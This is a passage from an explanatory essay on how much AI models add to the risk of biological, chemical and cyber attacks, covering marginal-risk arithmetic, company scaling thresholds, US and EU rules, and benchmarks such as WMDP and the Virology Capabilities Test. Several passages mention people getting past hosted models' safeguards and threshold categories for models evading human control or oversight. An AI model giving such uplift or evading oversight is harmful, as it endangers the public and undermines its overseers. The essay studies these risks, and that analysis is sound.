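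Help with errors may matter more than either, because many weapons programmes have failed at production. A manual can list common faults, but it cannot identify which one ruined a particular attempt. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares this help to technical support for someone who is bad with computers, except that it would last for weeks or months. If he is right, a model could supply some of the tacit knowledge that people have had to learn from one another. However, a model that only exchanges text cannot see what a novice is doing wrong, as a tutor at the next bench could. It has to rely on the novice's description, and he may leave out an important detail because he does not know it is important.

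A plotter who asks a chemist for help may be refused or reported to the police. A book carries no such risk, so a model's advantage here is only over a human tutor. A plotter can consult a model at any hour without letting another person into the secret. Aum Shinrikyo's secretive leaders might have used a capable model to get criticism from outside the cult. But a hosted model may refuse to help, and its developer may be monitoring its use. The advantage holds fully only for an open-weight model without safeguards, or for a hosted one whose safeguards have failed.

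Finally, a model can do some of the work itself, which a manual cannot. In 2023 this was mostly a prediction, and Amodei told the Senate that most AI systems still only talked to their users. But one of OpenAI's testers had already connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical catalogue and other tools, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. Grey and Segerie write that this kind of help removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person might do what had previously taken a team of experts. A model could carry out an entire cyberattack, but somebody still has to handle the materials for a physical weapon.

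A model could be more dangerous than a book even if some of these premises are false. If they were all true, the danger could still be too small to matter, because it also depends on who uses the model.

Amodei also argues in his essay that society has had some protection because the ability and the motive to kill on a large scale seldom occur in the same person. A person able to release a plague is probably a well-trained biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. Amodei mentions exceptions, among them Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while mailing bombs, but thinks they are rare. Most people who do want to kill strangers lack the skill and discipline to release a plague. A model that gave that ability to anyone who asked would remove this protection.

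### Marginal risk as a sum

Whether a model makes a large difference depends on how many people of each kind would try to use it, how much it would help them and how much harm they would do. For each type of actor, multiply three quantities:

number of actors × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm if they succeed

The marginal risk of the model is the sum of these products over all types of actor.

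Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 novices want to carry out an attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. The model adds 0.1 expected successes (1,000 × 0.0001). Suppose there are also 10 experts, and the model raises each one's chance from 5 to 6 per cent. That adds another 0.1 (10 × 0.01), even though the novices' chance doubled and the experts' rose by only a fifth. If an expert's attack would kill ten times as many people, the experts account for ten times as much of the added risk as the novices.

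The example shows why a percentage increase is not very informative without the original chance of success. Amodei writes that, according to Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. For the hypothetical novices, tripling would add 0.2 expected successes. If their original chance had been 1 per cent, it would add 20.

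Some people might make an attempt only because a model had made it seem possible. The formula can include them by setting their chance of success without the model to zero. With the same invented figures, 100 extra novices, each with a 0.02 per cent chance, would add 0.02 expected successes. Nobody has reliable values for any of these quantities, so the formula cannot produce a real estimate, but it makes disagreements easier to locate. For example, two people may agree that a model helps novices but disagree about how many novices would try.

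### Choosing the baseline

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose each of the same 1,000 novices has a 0.02 per cent chance with a new model.

| What the novices would otherwise have | Chance without the new model (invented) | Expected successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 0.005% | 0.15 |
| Books and internet search | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| Books, search and an older AI model | 0.018% | 0.02 |

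The new model is the same in every row, but its marginal risk is more than seven times as large in the first row as in the last. Someone deciding whether to release it today would reasonably use the last row, because people already have the older model. But ten such releases, each compared only with the one before, could all look harmless while the total risk grew a great deal. Measuring how much AI has changed the danger overall requires comparing the newest model with a world that has no AI models.

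In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to open-weight models. The baseline for comparison could be an existing technology, such as web search, or a hosted model. They warned that a fair comparison can't assume the hosted model is safe, because people can often get past its safeguards. If a plotter can misuse the hosted version almost as easily as the open one, releasing the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

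They proposed that anyone who claims that open-weight models increase a particular kind of misuse should

- describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
- assess how much of this misuse would happen without open-weight models
- assess how well society already defends itself
- present evidence of the additional risk
- consider how easily people could improve the defences
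- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues then examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They said an incomplete analysis could still be correct but did not establish an additional risk. They noted that open-weight models could produce accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but that the same information was on the internet.

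They worked through two cases themselves. They considered the marginal risk low when people use open-weight models to search software for security flaws, because attackers have long had automated tools for this and defenders can use the new models too. They considered it substantial for faked sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software could already produce these, but it took skill, whereas some image models run on a phone, and people had already used them to harm many victims. Released weights cannot be recalled in either case, so that fact alone does not determine how dangerous a release is. In early 2024, the evidence of danger was stronger for faked sexual images, which kill nobody directly, than for weapons, where it remained weak.

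Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh risks against the benefits of a release and cannot address unforeseen dangers. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model. That is reasonable for most harms, because mistakes usually become visible in time to correct them, but less so for a harm that might kill millions, because the evidence would come too late. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren had blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb because he feared that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation.

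### "The information is already public"

The early sceptics who compared chatbots with search engines had some official support. In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US Congress, concluded that language models did not, at the time, significantly increase the risk that someone would make a biological weapon, because they provided no information that was not already on the internet.

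OpenAI and Anthropic had given different answers to this. OpenAI largely accepted that the information was public and argued that GPT-4 made it quicker to find and easier to understand. Amodei claimed that some of the necessary knowledge was not available through Google at all, and in 2026 he added that by the end of 2023 models were "clearly" going beyond Google on some steps. His claim is more alarming and harder to check. Models learn mostly from human-written text, so a model would have to combine other facts to work out a step that nobody had written down. Models can do this, but a critic would want to see an example, and Anthropic has good reason to keep any example secret.

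*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence that companies and researchers had published by December 2024. It found four early studies of whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack, and only the MIT exercise did not compare chatbots with the internet. Two of the other three found no statistically significant benefit from a chatbot. In the third, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail for readers to judge whether it was significant. The paper concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet.

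This was a fair reading of the published studies, though small studies can miss a real effect. Kapoor and Bommasani were among the paper's 13 authors, so it is not a fully independent confirmation of their earlier work. Other authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and would bear some of the cost of new rules. Amodei runs a company that sells models, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

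The objection is somewhat weaker now because it depended partly on how capable the models were at the time. Peppin and colleagues expected this. They described biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and said that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

### Skill, materials and other defences

Peppin and colleagues' more lasting objection was that they knew of no study linking better information to success at the later steps of an attack, such as obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

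One of their sources for this figure was Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who devised the classroom exercise. He had published a paper in 2022 about preparing for a future "in which thousands can release new pandemics". The same number can support either side, because thirty thousand people is a tiny share of the world's population but far more than have ever been able to build a nuclear weapon at home.

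A difficult practical step limits how much a model can help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plotter has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory however good his plan is. If a model raises his chance of making a good plan from 10 to 100 per cent, his overall chance rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but a better plan can't raise it further. The argument over skill is therefore mainly about whether models can also raise his chance of succeeding in the laboratory.

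Peppin and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI found its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not enable non-experts to create one, because a model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. Amodei later wrote that sceptics had "retreated" to this objection after losing the argument about Google. That is unfair to people who had raised it about biology papers for at least a decade. Amodei's reply depends on the analogy with technical support, which only tests with people in laboratories could confirm.

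Peppin and colleagues were also doubtful about biological design tools, which often performed worse on practical problems than their reputation suggested. Progress was likely to be uneven because biological data are expensive to produce and often private. The researchers expected the danger to come mainly from governments and highly skilled users. That leaves fewer actors to worry about, but in the formula a few experts can matter as much as many novices.

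If obtaining materials is the real obstacle, as sceptics argue, governments might do better to make them harder to get than to restrict models. Amodei supports a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and pointed out in January 2026 that the United States had no such federal requirement. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that screening should have stopped. He sees screening as an addition to model safeguards, not a substitute. Better screening would still reduce the marginal risk of every model, including open-weight models, so the sceptics' objection is also a good argument for screening.

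### Few people want to do it

Amodei thinks the best objection is that biological weapons may not appeal to violent people, and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. The weapons might infect the attacker, are hard to aim at a chosen victim, and do not suit the military fantasies many killers have. A disturbed person may also lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with guidance from a model.

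Other people had raised it. David Manheim told Transformer that the first question about terrorism is "why there is so little of it", and answered that most people do not want to do it and are busy. Steph Batalis, who studies biotechnology at Georgetown University, said that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon. Both spoke in early 2026, when models were much more capable than GPT-4, but better models do not weaken the point.

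Attacks by biologists could be rare because there are few biologists. Suppose one person in a million, an invented rate, would make a determined attempt if able. At 10,000 new doctorates a year, American universities produce about 250,000 trained biologists in 25 years. That group would contain, on average, a quarter of one such person, while a country of 300 million would contain 300. So even if biologists have carried out almost no attacks, the danger could be serious if everyone gained their abilities. Amodei would add that biologists are less likely than other people to want to kill. But the true rate might also be one in a billion, and then the whole country would probably not contain even one such person.

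Amodei also replies that motives can change, and that organised terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, have shown patience that lone killers may lack. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries that a small chance adds up over millions of people and several years. A 1 per cent chance each year, for instance, becomes about an 18 per cent chance over 20 years. The same arithmetic applies to any rare disaster, though, and how much precaution it justifies depends on the yearly chance, which nobody has been able to measure.

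## Threat categories in company policies and law, 2023 to 2026

### From a broad worry to a short list

Companies had to decide which models to release and with what precautions, even though nobody could measure the yearly chance of an attack. They based their rules on what a model is able to do, because they could test that. If a model reaches a stated capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards ready before going further. Companies can apply such a rule without knowing how many people want to start a plague, but somebody has to choose which abilities to watch and where to set the thresholds.

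AI companies and the US government chose most of their threat categories in the second half of 2023. On 21 July, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test new models for several dangers, including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December. It tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, each on a scale from low to critical.

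These lists are much shorter than the taxonomy of language-model harms that DeepMind published two years earlier. The harms they omit moved to ordinary terms of use. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company separately forbids using its models for misinformation, incitement or fraud, but no threshold makes a release depend on a model's ability to do these things.

By 2025 the companies largely agreed on threat categories. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counted CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour as areas of consensus. This agreement is weaker evidence that the categories are right than it looks, because the companies did not choose them independently. If the first lists missed something important, later ones were likely to miss it too. Anthropic based its priorities partly on commissioned research,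 advice from forecasters and other experts, and conversations held through the forum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits Meta for some of its criteria. OpenAI had also admitted in 2023 that its choice of outside experts favoured risks that AI companies were already thinking about.

### Anthropic: from safety levels to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic modelled its first policy on biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous microbes. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-2 model might produce instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable or no better than what a search engine could find. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions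 of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI, notes that the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these general levels with thresholds for particular abilities. The weapons threshold, later called CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. In March 2025 the company added CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It had in mind a model that could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists perform about as well as a world-class state weapons team.

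Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic judges CBRN-3 by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The attackers are assumed to have money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is "hard to make in practice". It fixed the year to measure how much risk the current generation of models was creating. If each model were compared only with the one before, every release could look harmless even as the total risk grew. However, "online resources" is ambiguous for 2023, because ChatGPT was already publicly available.

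Other parts of the definition are loose. The summary of CBRN-3 requires help to create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, while the detailed appendix requires help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one. A model that helped only with laboratory work would meet the appendix's definition but not the summary's. Anthropic keeps a list of the specific abilities that concern it. It treats the list as sensitive and shares it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, so outsiders can't check exactly where the threshold lies.

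Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two weapons thresholds, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Both cover only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 keeps the earlier CBRN-3 threshold's wording about people with basic technical backgrounds but adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

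CB-2 applies to a model that could replace the scarce human expertise that most groups now lack and would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team design a new agent and carry the project through to release. Without it, or with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

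That wording dates from May 2026. Anthropic (2026) writes in its revision log that the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company terms, reports that earlier in the year CB-2 was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. The newer wording appears harder to meet, because a model could save an expert team a year of work without replacing a specialist the team lacks.

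Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe has shifted toward larger harms. In 2023 the term covered harms starting at thousands of deaths. The 2026 policy uses it for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The thresholds now appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to follow these recommendations but says it cannot commit to doing so alone, and it lists its own plans in a separate column. The table has no row for cyberattacks, which the 2025 policy had placed only under "ongoing assessment", partly because the same abilities might help defenders.

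### OpenAI: High and Critical

In April 2025, OpenAI simplified its scale to the two thresholds it currently uses, High and Critical. They apply to three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

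OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors enough help to create a known threat. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is closer to Anthropic's science graduate than to a member of the public. OpenAI measures the help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Other things being equal, this makes the threshold easier to reach than a baseline of 2023 models would.

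A model is Critical in this category if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most serious class. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a regulated or new biological threat with no human intervention. OpenAI expects that spreading the ability to create such a threat could cause millions of deaths. Under the framework, OpenAI puts most of its testing effort into biology and uses those results for the whole category, because biological threats are potentially worse than chemical ones.

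The cyber thresholds do not refer to novices, because the model may do the work itself. A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is rated Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

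OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using the old labels in November, when it rated another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

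### Google DeepMind and the differences in wording

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, initially had separate biological thresholds for amateurs and experts, similar to CB-1 and CB-2. A February 2025 revision combined them into a single CBRN threshold covering low-resourced actors and mass-casualty events. The threshold in the third version, from September 2025, applies to models that give people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in certain reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm at "severe scale".

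Google DeepMind's threshold uses expected harm, which is harm multiplied by its probability. This makes it the closest of the three to the calculation used earlier for marginal risk, but also the hardest to apply.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Kind of help | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CBRN-3 (2025) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Online resources of 2023 | Significant help with CBRN weapons | No figure |
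| Anthropic CB-1 (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated in the threshold | Significant help to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 (2026) | Well-funded team with recent PhDs | Best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Covid-19 or worse |
| OpenAI High (2025) | Novice with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 | Enables creation of known biological or chemical threats | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
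| OpenAI Critical (2025) | Expert, or the model with laboratory tools | Not stated in the threshold | New threat, or full production without human intervention | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift (2025) | People with low to medium resources | Not stated in the threshold | Uplift in reference scenarios | "Severe scale", no figure |

Gupta and colleagues found that most company frameworks share three elements: the users are not experts, the help must reliably lead to a weapon that somebody can produce and deploy, and the model must teach at an expert's level and make a material difference. But the same test results could put a model over one company's threshold and under another's, and each company judges its own results.

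The companies also let competitors' behaviour affect what happens after a model crosses a threshold, so safeguards may change even if the threshold's baseline is fixed. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must say so publicly, keep its own protections stronger than the rival's, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and an outside trust if an argument about competitors' behaviour plays a major role in a decision.

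### Five tests for a place on the list

OpenAI is unusual in publishing the tests that a danger must pass before the company will track it. The 2025 framework lists five, and a danger must pass all of them:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path by which the ability would cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
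- **Severe:** the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** the harm could not happen in the same way with the tools of about 2021, whether because of its scale, its cost or the kind of person responsible.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

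OpenAI's severity requirement excludes more harms than its other criteria. A repeat of Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack, which killed 14 people, would fall far short of the threshold, as would a repeat of the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. OpenAI may still catch the abilities behind a small chemical attack, because they could also be used in a larger one. But a harm that is small in each case, such as faked sexual images of real people, does not qualify however many victims there are, unless the economic damage adds up to hundreds of billions of dollars. The requirement covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage, so a government that used a model to watch and intimidate its critics might do enormous damage without meeting it.

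The requirement that a harm be net new excludes most ordinary crime, such as writing fraudulent emails, which people could already do in 2021. But a fraud that once took a gang of fifty and now takes one person might count as new. Slow harms, such as a gradual decline in trust or an increasing dependence on chatbots, fail the last requirement if society has time to respond.

Requiring a measurement is sensible for a company that must decide on a particular date whether to release a model. The requirement also favours dangers that researchers have already studied, because tests exist for those. Biology has many tests, partly because companies began to pay for them in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI uses the term "Research Categories" for dangers that it takes seriously but cannot yet track, and promises to develop threat models and tests for them.

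### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four original categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at the Critical level could create content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests, according to the definition quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI (2025) still listed the category in an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The April revision removed it and did not make it a Research Category.

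OpenAI's first reason was that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as laws and technical standards for labelling AI-generated content. Its second was that the risks did not fit the criteria for severe harm. It said it would keep studying persuasion and investigating influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use released models.

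OpenAI did not say which of the five tests persuasion failed. It probably did not fail on measurement, since OpenAI had been rating models on persuasion for more than a year. It more likely failed on severity. A propaganda campaign may influence an election, but it is hard to trace a path from there to thousands of deaths, and people have some time to respond. These are reasonable grounds for leaving out the propaganda that models could write in 2025.

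The need for a response from society is a weaker reason for leaving out the Critical level for persuasion. thezvi agreed that some persuasion needs such a response but objected that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". A model able to talk almost anyone into almost anything could recruit helpers for any of the other attacks. The need for a wider response is also not one of the five tests, and it applies just as well to biological weapons, where OpenAI recommends better public policy and preparation for pandemics. The company accepted an indirect route to harm for AI self-improvement, which might speed up research until human oversight fails, so it could have accepted one for persuasion too.

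Other developers reached different conclusions. Anthropic said in a footnote that highly persuasive models might be risky, but that it did not understand the ability well enough to include it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

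### Where the nuclear and radiological categories went

OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category in the same revision. It argued that basic facts about nuclear weapons are public, but that building a working one requires extensive classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. It could not study the problem fully outside a classified setting. Its models still refuse dangerous questions on the subject, and it would consult the US government about stronger measures if a model showed real ability.

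This explanation is persuasive for nuclear weapons, since even the Nth Country physicists' design would have been a very small part of the cost of a bomb. It is weak for radiological weapons, which involve no nuclear explosion and require far less industry. OpenAI says little about them except that nuclear risks are probably much more severe and therefore deserve priority. The real reason may be OpenAI's severity test, since a radiological attack would be unlikely to kill thousands.

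Anthropic's two current weapons thresholds also omit both categories. This fits poorly with the study by Gupta and colleagues, which covered all four kinds of weapon and confirmed material uplift only for radiological ones. The study's minimum was 100 casualties, much lower than OpenAI's, so the two positions do not strictly conflict. Google DeepMind and the main laws still use the full CBRN category.

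### The same categories in public rules

Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples: such a model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception.

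A model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards, because the definition depended on what the model could do without them. In practice, the government required reports from developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold was meant for biological design tools, which can be much smaller than chatbots. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

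At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own risk categories. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific, naming models that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight.

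The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the order's definition into advice for developers in *NIST AI 800-1*, a draft guide to managing misuse of dual-use foundation models. It recommends that they identify likely attackers, estimate how much a model would add to what attackers can already do, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. A second draft, in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk and added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The guide is voluntary and sets no casualty figure.

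The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that significantly affect the European market, through the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model counts as one of these models if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

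That definition is broad enough to include most of the harms in the old taxonomies. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, narrows it to four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. According to Chin's summary, the code's criteria for choosing systemic risks include high speed, cascading effects, harm that is hard to reverse, and asymmetric impact, where a few people can do great damage. These resemble OpenAI's tests, but the code does not require thousands of deaths. A danger to democratic elections can qualify as a threat to fundamental rights.

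OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the European and Californian rules. The framework covers harmful manipulation along with cybersecurity, CBRN and loss of control, so persuasion is again a category in OpenAI's policies. The Preparedness Framework still does not track it.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California and New York put numbers into law. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

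- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The Oklahoma City bomb killed more than three times as many people as the threshold in California's law. But a model that helped someone build another would not create a catastrophic risk under that law, because a conventional bomb is not a CBRN weapon. The cyber provision is also narrow, covering attacks that a model carries out on its own but probably not those that a criminal directs at every step.

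New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely adopts California's definition, including its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

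An attack that killed 60 people could thus count as catastrophic under California's law but fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's financial threshold is also at least a hundred times higher than California's. OpenAI uses its thresholds to help determine which abilities might delay a release. California's lower thresholds are easier to justify because they mainly determine what a large developer must assess and describe in public, and the law does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Anthropic expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition in its main policy and addresses California's law in a separate document.

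GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. Governments also influenced company frameworks, since Anthropic describes its policy as a way of meeting the White House and Seoul commitments. California's SB 53 states one exception more plainly than any company threshold does. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model produces if the information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

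### A beginner and a textbook

Suppose a student cannot follow a microbiology textbook's chapter on how viruses enter cells, and she asks a model for help. The model identifies what she has misunderstood and explains the chapter, which includes some dual-use knowledge, until she understands it.

The exchange clearly meets one of the definitions used in testing. Gupta and colleagues score a model on whether it teaches as accurately, clearly and deeply as an educator with a relevant PhD and experience teaching non-experts, so a model that explains the chapter that well passes. They score material uplift separately, and the explanation alone does not show any.

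Explaining a chapter to a student meets none of the company thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model Low if its information on CBRN threats was about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and Anthropic's first policy used the same comparison. Under OpenAI's current wording, the explanation belongs to the tracked category, which includes "skill-building" and access to expert knowledge. The explanation may be better than anything available in 2021, but it does not enable the student to create a known threat, so the model is not High. For the same reason, it does not meet CB-1, and it falls far short of CB-2. Google DeepMind's wording is less clear, because a tiny increase in ability across millions of students could in principle add to expected harm, but one explained chapter is hardly uplift in a weapons scenario.

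The public definitions lead to similar conclusions. The test in Biden's order was whether a model *substantially* lowered the barrier to CBRN weapons, and the test in the European code is whether it *significantly* lowers that barrier. This model does neither. Its developer may still have duties under these rules, but only because the model is large. Under California's definition, the lesson may be expert-level, but it is not assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, and the textbook's contents are already public.

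The answers become less certain if the lessons continue. Under CBRN-3, an attacker could have up to a year with the model, and an ambitious beginner would spend much of that year doing what the student did. If a few hundred explanations, plus help with planning and correcting mistakes, enabled her to get from the first chapter to a working weapon, the model would meet CBRN-3 even though every fact was in a library. It would meet CB-1 only if the weapon also had serious potential for catastrophic damage.

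California's exception is harder to apply to a year of tutoring like this. Each explanation might resemble a passage in some textbook, so a developer could argue that the law excludes them all. But the tutor also chose the order of the lessons for her and noticed her mistakes, which a textbook can't do. In the *Progressive* case, the government similarly argued that public facts can become dangerous once somebody brings them together. SB 53 does not define "substantially similar form", so it is unclear whether a tutor's help counts as public because the same material is in a public manual.

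## Tests of whether models help attackers, 2023 to 2026

Directly testing whether a year of lessons from a model could enable a beginner to make a working weapon would require somebody to build one. Researchers instead test what a model knows, whether people who use it write better attack plans, and whether they do better at laboratory work with harmless materials. Testing a model's knowledge is by far the cheapest of these, but a model may do well on such a test and still leave its users unable to do the practical work.

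### WMDP and what a low score shows

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, though a later version has 3,668. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because the team did not want to publish questions about how to build weapons. Specialists described how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions about knowledge that comes shortly before the dangerous steps or is closely related to them. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to US export controls.

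A model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model could help, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may be unable to combine separate facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. GPT-4 could already answer about 82 per cent of the biology questions when the benchmark came out, so WMDP soon could no longer show that the leading models lacked dangerous knowledge. Researchers still use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model.

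A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. SecureBio wrote another test, on human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and reported that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, a capable model with strict safeguards gets the same score as a model that can't answer the questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

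SecureBio's best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), is harder and more practical. It has 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, many of them about why an experiment has gone wrong, and some include images. The test concentrates on methods with dual-use potential but leaves out openly hazardous material. To get a question right, a model or person must identify every true statement in a list of four to ten, with no partial credit. Someone guessing at random would get about one question in 16 right with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten.

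This partly explains why even experts do badly. SecureBio gave about three dozen virologists questions from their own fields. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, could use any resource except AI or a colleague, and averaged about 22 per cent. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of them on questions in their own specialities. Later that year, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave some of the questions to people with little or no biological training (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

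| Who answered | Score on the VCT |
|---|---|
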